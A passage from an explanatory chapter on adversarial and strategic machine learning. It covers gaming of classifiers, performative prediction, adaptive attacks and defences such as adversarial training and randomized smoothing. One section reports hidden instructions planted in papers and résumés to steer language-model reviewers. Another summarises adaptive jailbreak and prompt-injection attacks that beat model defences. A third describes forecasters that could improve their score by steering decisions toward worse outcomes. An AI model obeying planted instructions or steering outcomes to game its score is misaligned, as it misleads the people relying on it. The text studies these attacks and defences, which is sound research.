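They used the formula to choose a better balance between network size and data, and their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about 3 points above the previous record. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited resources. Getting close to that would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their largest training run used a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, about a billion times fewer. The prediction therefore extends a fitted curve far beyond the data, and a different training method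 could follow a different curve.

To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. The people classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If they had also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

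Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed what the original label described. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had effectively turned the image into a picture of a different object. A budget of 8/255 is therefore sometimes large enough to change the right answer, at least in images this small, and no classifier should be expected to keep the old label when it does.

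Three people are too few for a precise estimate, and as members of the team they knew what kind of images they were looking at. The attack also targeted the network, so images designed to fool people might have lowered their score. Still, invalid images don't explain why the network did worse than people. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 percentage points.

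## What happens when the people being scored change their behaviour?

Loan applicants want to be approved whether or not approval is the correct decision. Some of those who adjust to the lender's model deserve the loan and some don't, so unlike people trying to avoid detection, they don't all gain from the model's errors. Strategic classification is the study of how people adjust to a model that makes decisions about them, and how the model should account for this.

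### Raising the bar

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 700, and this rule is exactly right as long as nobody manipulates their score. Approval is worth 10 to every applicant, and each added point costs 1. Someone at 695 can pay 5 to reach 700 and come out 5 ahead. Someone at 690 would break even, and we assume they also raise their score. Everyone from 690 to 699 then gets a loan their original score didn't qualify them for.

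The lender can respond by raising the bar to 710. Someone with a true score of 699 would have to pay 11 for an approval worth 10, so they give up. Someone with a true score of 700 pays 10 and passes. Every decision is correct again, but applicants with true scores from 700 to 709 have to pay to get a loan they already deserved. With one applicant at each whole score, the total cost is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 under either bar, but raising the bar shifts that cost from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

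*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier *f*. The Contestant, whose true features are *x*, then presents the features *x*′ that maximise the value of the decision *f*(*x*′) minus the cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). The Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly according to their true features. It should therefore choose the classifier that is most accurate after people respond, even if another fits their original features better.

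The Jury can also choose partly at random, a possibility that *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) examines. If the chance of approval rose by 9 percentage points with each point of credit score, an extra point would be worth 0.9 and cost 1, so nobody would buy one. Applicants would save the 55, but the lender would make some random errors near 700.

Moving the bar works only because every applicant spends the same amount to gain a point. Suppose one applicant spends 0.5 per point and another spends 2. With the bar at 710, the first can climb from 695 by spending 7.5 and get an undeserved loan. The second, whose true score is 704, deserves a loan but would have to spend 12 to get it, which is more than the loan is worth to them. No single bar gives both applicants the right decision.

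With many features, finding a good classifier can take too much computation. Hardt and colleagues proved that designing a nearly optimal one is NP-hard in general, but gave an efficient method for a class of costs called separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls that class unrealistic because it makes changing between any two sets of feature values free in at least one direction. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that with general costs, it is hard to find even a local optimum, roughly a classifier that no small change would improve.

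Some lenders and colleges can also accept only a limited number of applicants. Vorobeychik points out that an applicant's chances then depend on what the others do. If a college admits the 100 highest scorers and every applicant pays for ten extra points, the same 100 get in and everyone has wasted the money.

### Gaming and improvement

Gaming occurs when a person changes what a model measures about them without changing what it is meant to predict. A loan applicant who borrows a friend's savings for the day the lender checks the account is gaming, but one who pays off a debt improves both their score and their ability to repay. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) note that people's responses may be desirable, as when an exam makes students study. As an example of gaming, they report that after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions,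 people underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer and qualify for aid.

The size of a change doesn't show whether an applicant has improved or just gamed the model. Some systems offer rejected applicants algorithmic recourse, the smallest change that would get them accepted. Vorobeychik observes that finding this change is essentially the same calculation as an evasion attack. The advice helps applicants improve if the feature they change affects the outcome being predicted, but otherwise it only helps them cheat.

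*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives three conditions for harmful gaming: the model relies on a proxy that is only loosely tied to what the decision maker cares about, people can alter the proxy, and the alterations lead to mistaken decisions. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. They were responding to the lenders' models, but people who save for this reason still have the savings, so the third condition may not be met.

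Hiding instructions to an automated judge is a much clearer case of gaming. Some reviewers and employers ask a language model to assess a paper or a résumé, and the model may follow a sentence hidden there in white or tiny type. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained such instructions, for example to give only a positive review. One co-author defended the practice as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers who use AI.

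Estimates of how often job applicants try to trick AI screening vary widely. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI, while the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that about 1% of résumés contained such tricks. These figures count attempts, so they don't measure how many applicants got a better result. Raising the score needed to pass does little to prevent this kind of gaming, because a weak applicant can add hidden text as easily as a strong one.

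### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

Tax authorities, police forces and lenders often keep their criteria secret because they expect people to exploit those criteria. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a secret formula to help choose which tax returns to audit, and doesn't tell taxpayers their own scores. Defenders of this policy argue that if the criteria were public, people who didn't meet them would cheat more, knowing an audit was unlikely.

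Cofone and Strandburg think gaming is a real danger but much rarer than decision makers claim. People can seldom falsify the data directly, so they usually have to change the behavior behind it, which may be difficult or expensive. A model that combines many features is also harder to game than a simple rule. Decision makers can often publish part of a model safely, and they may exaggerate the risk of gaming because secrecy suits them for other reasons.

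A complicated model offers less protection when people can test it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who targeted an African lender. The lender kept its approval rules secret, so he spent several months studying its approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day.

Secrecy can also harm the lender by making honest people guess wrong. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers applicants who don't know the classifier, estimate it from examples they have seen, and respond to their estimate. Suppose the lender has secretly moved its bar to 710, and someone whose true score is 703 guesses that the bar is 715. Raising their score by 12 points isn't worth it to them, so they do nothing and the lender turns them down. If the bar had been public, they would have raised their score by 7 points and passed.

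### Paying people in Nairobi to fool an app

Digital lenders in Kenya use data on applicants' phone behaviour to decide whom to lend to. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment that imitated such a lender with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, they paid participants according to what an app predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

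The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level. Each week it offered every participant one of three kinds of challenge:

1. In control weeks, people received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In simple challenges, the app paid for one behavior, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to a limit of 250. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) The researchers assigned the behaviors and rates at random, and some rates were negative, so people lost money for each action.
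3. In complex challenges, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders for trying out different behavior.

The simple challenges revealed what it cost people to change each behavior. The researchers assumed that doing something *k* more times than usual in a week costs ½*ck*². Someone who receives *β* per action then gains *βk* − ½*ck*², which is largest when *k* = *β*/*c*. Since the researchers set *β* and could observe *k*, they could estimate *c*. The last column below follows from the same formula:

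| Behavior | Estimated *c* | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 1 |
| Adding a second to average call length | 3.1 million | Practically none |

People also differed in gaming ability, and those in the top tenth found it at least twice as easy to change their behavior as those in the bottom tenth. These differences are the main reason gaming makes the predictions worse. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the app could subtract 29 from every count, much as the lender added 10 to its bar. But if some people send 40 extra and others 20, the count reflects both their usual behavior and their skill at gaming.

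An ordinary linear model predicts the right payment *y* from normal behavior *x*, using a constant *α* and a weight *β*. The adjusted model chooses *α* and *β* to minimize the average of

(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *α* − *β*(*x<sub>i</sub>* + *β*/*c<sub>i</sub>*))²,

where *i* stands for a person and *β*/*c<sub>i</sub>* is that person's expected response to the weight itself. The model accepts a slightly worse fit to normal behavior in exchange for a better fit to the behavior it will cause.

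For income, the ordinary model added 0.625 cents per call made, subtracted 0.395 per text sent, and added 0.065 per text received. The adjusted model added slightly less per call (0.542) and subtracted much less per text sent (0.107). It dropped texts received and instead subtracted 0.121 per evening text, which is harder to manipulate.

The researchers then used both models to pay people and measured how far the payments were from those that people's true characteristics called for. The table gives the root mean squared error, a kind of typical error, in dollars:

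| | Income: ordinary | Income: adjusted | All outcomes: ordinary | All outcomes: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior, control weeks | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Challenge with the formula hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Challenge with the formula shown | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people could see the formula, the adjusted model's error across all outcomes was 11% lower than the ordinary model's, a difference unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.021). The difference for income alone could easily be chance (*p* = 0.495). Showing people the ordinary model's formula raised its error by 23% compared with hiding it. The adjusted model's error with its formula shown was only 9.3% higher than the ordinary model's with its formula hidden.

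So hiding the formula protected the ordinary model in this experiment. People who couldn't see it mostly failed to work out what it rewarded, and on average, more than half of the behaviors moved in the wrong direction. But they had little chance to learn, while real borrowers can practice for months and share what they find. Each challenge lasted a week, and according to the paper's 2026 online appendix, nobody who had seen the formula for an outcome later received a hidden challenge for the same outcome.

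Both models were also weak predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. When people were shown the formula, the model of their responses predicted the adjusted rule's error well ($4.02, against an actual $4.13) but greatly overestimated the ordinary rule's error ($7.78, against an actual $4.64). The results are good evidence that allowing for manipulation helps when people know the formula, but they don't show how much a real lender would save.

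### Retraining until nothing changes

Most companies wait for people to adapt and then retrain the model on the new data. The lender from the first example could do this too. Suppose again that there is one applicant at each score, and that the lender learns from repayments which of its borrowers were truly qualified. It sets the bar at 700 and finds ten unqualified borrowers and one qualified borrower with a score of exactly 700. On this data a bar of 701 would have been better, so it raises the bar by a point, and people respond again:

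| Bar | Qualified people exactly at the bar | Unqualified people exactly at the bar | Best bar for this data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 | 10 | 701 |
| 701 | 2 | 9 | 702 |
| 702 | 3 | 8 | 703 |
| 703 | 4 | 7 | 704 |
| 704 | 5 | 6 | 705 |
| 705 | 6 | 5 | No better bar |

The lender stops raising the bar at 705 because rejecting everyone with that score would now lose six good borrowers to avoid five bad ones. It makes five errors each time, although a bar of 710 would make none. The lender can't learn this from its data, because the five unqualified people will stop trying to reach the bar only once it is too high for them.

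Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the term performative prediction for models that influence the data they are supposed to predict. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that results from using model *θ*, and let *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) be the model's loss on a case *z*. Retraining chooses the model with the smallest average loss on data from the last one:

*θ*<sub>next</sub> minimizes E<sub>*z*∼*D*(*θ*<sub>last</sub>)</sub> *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*).

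A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model back. As Perdomo explains, the data that a stable model produces can't refute the claim that it is optimal. A performatively optimal model has the smallest loss on the data that it produces itself:

*θ*<sub>best</sub> minimizes E<sub>*z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub> *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*).

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the optimal model's loss is never higher than a stable model's. In the lender's case, 705 is stable and 710 is optimal.

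Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model with nearly minimal loss if the model affects the data weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved. Their theory includes strategic classification as a special case. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the theory differs from most other work on the subject because it assumes that the data change smoothly as the model changes and doesn't model what each person wants.

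Repeated retraining may also never settle on a stable model. Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation with three behaviors, using numbers chosen to show how bad the problem can get. An ordinary model had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining lowered the error to 1,491, but retraining again raised it to 4,215, and the errors were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. The adjusted model had an error of 6.86. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, about four rounds of retraining nearly matched the adjusted model, but performance then began to deteriorate.

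A stable model can even be the worst one available. Suppose a bank charges borrowers more if it expects them to default, and the higher payments make default more likely. If the bank forecasts a default probability of *p*, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*. If it first forecasts 20%, 32% of borrowers will default. If it then raises its forecast to 32%, 39% will default. As the bank keeps updating, its forecast will approach 50%, where it is correct.

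If we measure error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a default and 0 for repayment), the stable forecast of 50% has an average error of 0.25. If the bank always forecasts 0%, a fifth of borrowers default and the average error is 0.20. It is also 0.20 if the bank always forecasts 100%, since a fifth of borrowers then repay. Every other forecast has a smaller average error than the stable one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which retraining reliably leads to the model with the highest loss. If borrowers reacted less strongly to the forecast, with a default rate such as 0.4 + 0.2*p*, the stable forecast would still be 50%, but it would have the smallest error.

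### A forecaster that gains by steering outcomes

The bank's forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, but the first leads to 20% defaults and the second to 80%. Training a forecaster only for accuracy therefore does not favour the first forecast, and in other cases a harmful forecast will score better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it.

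If the forecaster predicts 90%, the patients get the extra care and only 20% die. If it predicts 20%, they don't get the care and 90% die. Either way, the forecast is off by 70 percentage points. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent the extra care, so 90% of the patients die and the forecast is off by only 20 points. A system trained only on past records may never learn to make this forecast, but one that searches for the highest-scoring forecast could find it, and so could a process that keeps the best-scoring forecasters.

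The hospital could instead ask for a forecast for each treatment and choose the treatment with the lower risk. Only the forecast for the chosen treatment can be checked against what happens. If the true risk is 20% with extra care and 90% without, an honest forecaster would report those figures and the hospital would give the care. The forecaster's expected squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if it falsely claimed a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital would withhold the care, and the expected error would be only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk is 90% than when it is 20%. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision maker chooses the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities.

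Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how much better it does than the other. If both are honest, their errors are equal and each scores zero, whichever treatment the hospital chooses. Neither can gain by steering the hospital toward the more predictable outcome, because the other forecaster would benefit just as much.

The hospital also follows whichever forecast is more favorable for each treatment. If one forecaster falsely claims a 95% risk with extra care and the other honestly says 20%, the hospital gives the care. The liar's expected squared error is 0.16 + (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.72, so the liar scores about −0.56 and the honest forecaster about +0.56. If both lied, either could earn this gain by telling the truth. Hudson proves that the decision maker chooses the best action in every equilibrium, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this.

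The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real ones don't. Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks that could gain by steering the decision became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. The method also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it, and worked faster than removing the incentive, at least when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

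## Which defences hold once the attacker knows about them?

Real attackers can study a defence and look for a way around it, so showing that it stops existing attacks is not enough. Researchers therefore judge defences by adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so a single successful attack shows that the defence fails.

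### Re-testing published defenses

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed high robustness against white-box attackers. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the model's gradient useless to an attacker without removing most of the inputs that fooled the model.

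A defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. Tiny changes to the image usually disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it makes no progress. But because the rounded image looks much like the original, the attacker can send each image through the real defence and compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. The result is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. If a defence changes its input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

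With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%. They partially defeated the seventh, leaving 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

They also list signs that a test has missed a model's weaknesses. A one-step attack may do better than one that takes many steps, or a black-box attack may do better than a white-box one. An attack may also sometimes fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It could then replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so any failure must come from a flaw in the search.

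Almost no papers on defenses included adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then re-tested 13 recent defenses from ICLR and two other major conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Their attacks got past all 13, and most of the defenses were no more robust than a baseline model.

The inventors had often tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, lets each layer of a network pass on only its *k* largest values. A small change to the input can change which values pass, so the output jumps and the gradient poorly predicts how it will change. In such cases, a white-box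 attacker can do better by measuring the model's scores on nearby inputs, as a black-box attacker would.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they didn't leave out any defence that withstood their attacks, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already written in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect.

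Defences for language models have had similar problems. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, like the hidden text in résumés. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested defences against both, adapting their attacks to each defence. One attacker, a program that improved by trial and error, often learned to write text that looked like instructions from the system's operator. The attacks consistently got past the defences, some of which offered essentially no protection. The paper compares this with earlier work on images, where training a model on a fixed set of attacks didn't prepare it for new ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that a defence can seem more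 secure than it is when the attacks used to test it aren't adapted to it.

Recent privacy research offers evidence of the same problem. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing faces in a model's training data. They changed only the attack's loss function and step size. On one set of faces, this raised the measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Against the NegLS defence, the share of successful reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

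### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model while training it and teaching it the right answers to the altered inputs. It chooses the parameters *θ* that solve

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*,*y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*δ*</sub> *L*(*f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ],

where every feature's change in *δ* is at most *ε*. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the permitted change that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum is the trainer's, to find parameters that keep this damage small on average. In practice, the program alternates between them:

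1. Take a few training examples.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a harmful change to each one.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed examples, and return to step 1.

For a linear model, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, the attacker could shift the score by 1.0. With a model that has ten weights of size 0.1, the attacker could shift it by only 0.1. If the two models predict about equally well, adversarial training will favor the one with ten weights.

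Adversarial training fits a model to inputs that have been altered to maximise its loss. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large neural network, so the model's robustness depends on how strong the training attack is. Tramèr and colleagues found papers that combined a new defence with adversarial training and got less robustness than from adversarial training alone. The training attack had failed to find the harmful changes, so the model never learned to resist them.

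Adversarial training has the best record of any practical defense for image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could reduce one such model to 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, which was consistent with its developers' claims. The best robust accuracy at that budget is now about 75%. However, training with ten attack steps per example takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual, and adversarially trained models normally make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

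The protection also depends on the kind of attack used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. KataGo's repairs similarly worked against familiar attacks but not new ones.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can prove that an answer won't change, whatever method the attacker uses. It takes an ordinary classifier, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number in the input, and records the label. After doing this many times, it returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the method its usual certificate in 2019. If the most common label has probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

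*R* = *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can alter the answer. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the value that a standard Gaussian number stays below with probability *p*. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, it is 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, because no other shape lets the label's probability fall faster. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of this boundary, the original input is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, away from it. If the attacker moves the input by less than that, more than half of the copies stay on the same side.

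| Probability of the most common label | Certified distance for *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

The defender has to estimate *p* from a sample, which takes a lot of computation. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 99.3%, which gives a distance of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the distance rises to 1.91. More noise increases *R* for a given *p*, but it also makes the images harder to classify, so *p* and overall accuracy tend to fall.

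The certified distances are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over a color image of 32 by 32 pixels moves each value by about 3/255. An attacker who can move each value by up to 8/255 can make changes of length up to 1.74, so a certificate for 0.64 doesn't cover all of them. In a 224 by 224 image, an evenly spread change of length 0.64 moves each value by less than half of 1/255.

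The certificate also doesn't cover changes that are large by this measure but leave the meaning intact, such as moving an object slightly to one side. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues as an adaptive attack on certified defences. The attack uses changes too large for the certificate to rule out but hard for a person to notice. It shows that a real attacker can ignore the limit the proof assumes, even though the mathematics is correct.

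Finally, the certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If a smoothed classifier mistakes a harmful image for a harmless one, it is guaranteed to make the same mistake on every image within the certified distance.

### Giving a querying attacker less to work with

The owner of a deployed model can also change what it returns without changing the model itself. This doesn't move the decision boundary, so the inputs that fool the model still exist. The aim is to make them impractical to find with black-box access.

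One way to hide the slope from an attacker is to round the scores. In the earlier example of slope estimation, a service that rounds to two decimal places would return 0.30 for both 0.304 and 0.300, so the slope would appear to be zero. But the attacker can take steps ten times as long. If the slope stays about the same, the service will return 0.32 and 0.28, and the attacker can estimate the slope again.

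Returning only labels is a stricter version of the same idea. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), powerful score-based attacks may need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. This is an obstacle for attackers, but honest users lose the scores too. A doctor, for example, may need to know whether a diagnosis has a probability of 51% or 99%.

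The service can instead add random noise to its input or output. An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.01, measuring a difference of 0.004 to within about a quarter of its size takes 200 repetitions of each query. The noise therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't stop it. Noise can also change the predicted label. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, one defence that added noise to images lowered a network's ordinary accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the amount of noise.

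Random Logit Scaling is a defence that randomly changes a classifier's probabilities without changing the label. Classifiers compute a raw score called a logit for each class and then convert the logits to probabilities. Before this conversion, the defence multiplies all the logits by a random positive number, using a new one for each query. If two classes have logits of 2 and 1, the first normally gets a probability of 73%. Multiplying the logits by 0.5 lowers this to 62%, while multiplying them by 5 raises it to 99.3%. If the probability changes between two queries, the attacker can't tell how much of the change came from altering the image.

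On CIFAR-10, this defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.9% with multipliers from 0.5 to 10, and to 43.1% with multipliers from 0.5 to 1,000. In a separate test, an attacker that averaged ten answers per step raised its success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against the narrower range, but only from 36.3% to 42.5% against the wider one. The defence also widened the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy from 2.7 percentage points to 4.0 or 4.5, depending on the range.

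With the wider range, the multiplier is above 10 about 99% of the time, which would put the probability in the two-class example above 99.99%. The service then comes close to returning only labels. An attacker who sees scores for three classes may also be able to cancel the multiplier. If the logits are 4, 3 and 0, the gap between the top two is a quarter of the gap between the highest and the lowest, whatever number multiplies them, and the attacker can calculate both gaps from the logarithms of the probabilities. Averaging does not use this ratio, so the test may understate what an attacker who knows the defence could do.

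Rate limits work only if the service can tell who is sending the queries. If each account may send 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 takes 100 days with one account but one day with 100 accounts. Rate limits also do nothing against an attacker who has already copied the model.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

Some defences return scores that lead the attacker in the wrong direction. Three papers from 2026 examine this approach, and all respond to a 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA).

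An attacker who sees scores usually tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the current label minus the score of its closest rival. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. The first version of AAA reversed the margin within intervals. With an interval length of 6, it showed a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2, so the displayed margin rose as the attacker made progress. An attacker who knows this can look for increases instead. A later version used a wave, so that the displayed margin moved with the true margin in some places and against it in others.

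Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat the wave version of AAA by reversing the attack's direction whenever it stopped making progress. On one ImageNet classifier, this lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. In July 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues described essentially the same tactic and called it the Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same defence, it increased the success rate of Square Attack from 45.8% to 81.4%, though successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

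The Dashed Line Defense is meant to resist this tactic. It divides each interval into many narrow strips and alternates between two formulas. With the settings that Fu and colleagues used, a true margin *m* between 0 and 6 appears as 1.8 + 0.7*m* in one strip and 1.8 − 0.3*m* in the next:

| True margin | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| 3.06 | 0.88 |
| 2.90 | 3.83 |
| 2.82 | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | 3.69 |
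| 2.58 | 1.03 |

An attacker who moves from 2.90 to 2.82 sees a large improvement. After that, 2.70 and 2.58 look worse, although they are better for the attacker, and 3.06 looks better, although it is worse. Looking for increases instead doesn't help, because it would lead the attacker from 2.82 back to 2.90.

Fu and colleagues tested the defense on three ImageNet classifiers with four versions of Square Attack, allowing 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the lowest accuracy that any version produced:

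| Classifier | No defense | AAA (wave) | Noise added to input | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 36.8% | 53.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 41.5% | 53.8% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

The version of the attack that did best against Dashed Line sometimes accepted steps that looked worse, which helped it escape from misleading scores. It was otherwise a poor attack, leaving the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for the standard attack. But Dashed Line hardly slowed it, so a more efficient attack that tolerates misleading scores might do much better.

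Fu and colleagues also proved that the standard attack is very unlikely to succeed against a randomized version of their defense, even with unlimited queries, if the initial margin is large enough and each step changes the margin only slightly. In their tests, the attack still fooled WideResNet-50 on almost 30% of images despite this defense, so these conditions can't have held for every image.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues proposed a defence that uses the model's actual gradient. For each query, it calculates which direction would help the attacker most, then adjusts the probabilities to point to a different one without changing the label. The calculation needs access to the model's internals and makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

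On a CIFAR-10 network, Gradient Confusion reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%. Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet classifier called ViT-B/16, with these success rates:

| Defense | Averaging ten answers | Reversing direction (Pendulum) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA (wave) | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

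Judged by the attacker's better result in each row, Gradient Confusion is the strongest of the three defenses. But the plain Square Attack with a limit on each pixel value succeeded on 33.8% of images against Gradient Confusion on the same classifier. The paper doesn't make clear whether the adaptive attacks used the same kind of limit. If they did, the plain attack was more effective than the adaptive ones, and Gradient Confusion's lead over Random Logit Scaling would shrink to about two percentage points.

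Neither attack was built for Gradient Confusion. Averaging is meant to counter randomness, but Gradient Confusion isn't random, and reversing direction is meant to counter AAA. Tramèr and colleagues criticized this kind of reuse in 2020. The researchers also allowed only 1,000 queries per image, about a third of what successful Pendulum attacks had needed on average in the July tests.

The Pendulum paper did not test Dashed Line, and Javeri and colleagues did not compare their defence with it. The papers used different models and query limits, so their figures don't show which defence is better. The figures also come from the people who proposed the defences, and one researcher worked on both the Pendulum and Gradient Confusion papers. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no independent test of Dashed Line or Gradient Confusion. Both defences leave the predicted label unchanged,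 so neither protects against attackers who ignore the scores and can make thousands of queries.

### Models that change after deployment

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" for an attacker who repeats one mistake, as the spammer with one lucky message could. If a model's ordinary error rate is *r*, it takes about 1/*r* random tries to find a mistake. An attacker who submits *m* inputs in total and repeats the first mistake causes an error rate of about

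1 − 1/(*rm*).

For *r* = 2% and *m* = 10,000, that is 99.5%. Keeping it to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Adversarial training and certified defences don't solve this problem, because the attacker can find an image that the model gets wrong without altering one. Randomising the model's answers helps only somewhat, because the attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time.

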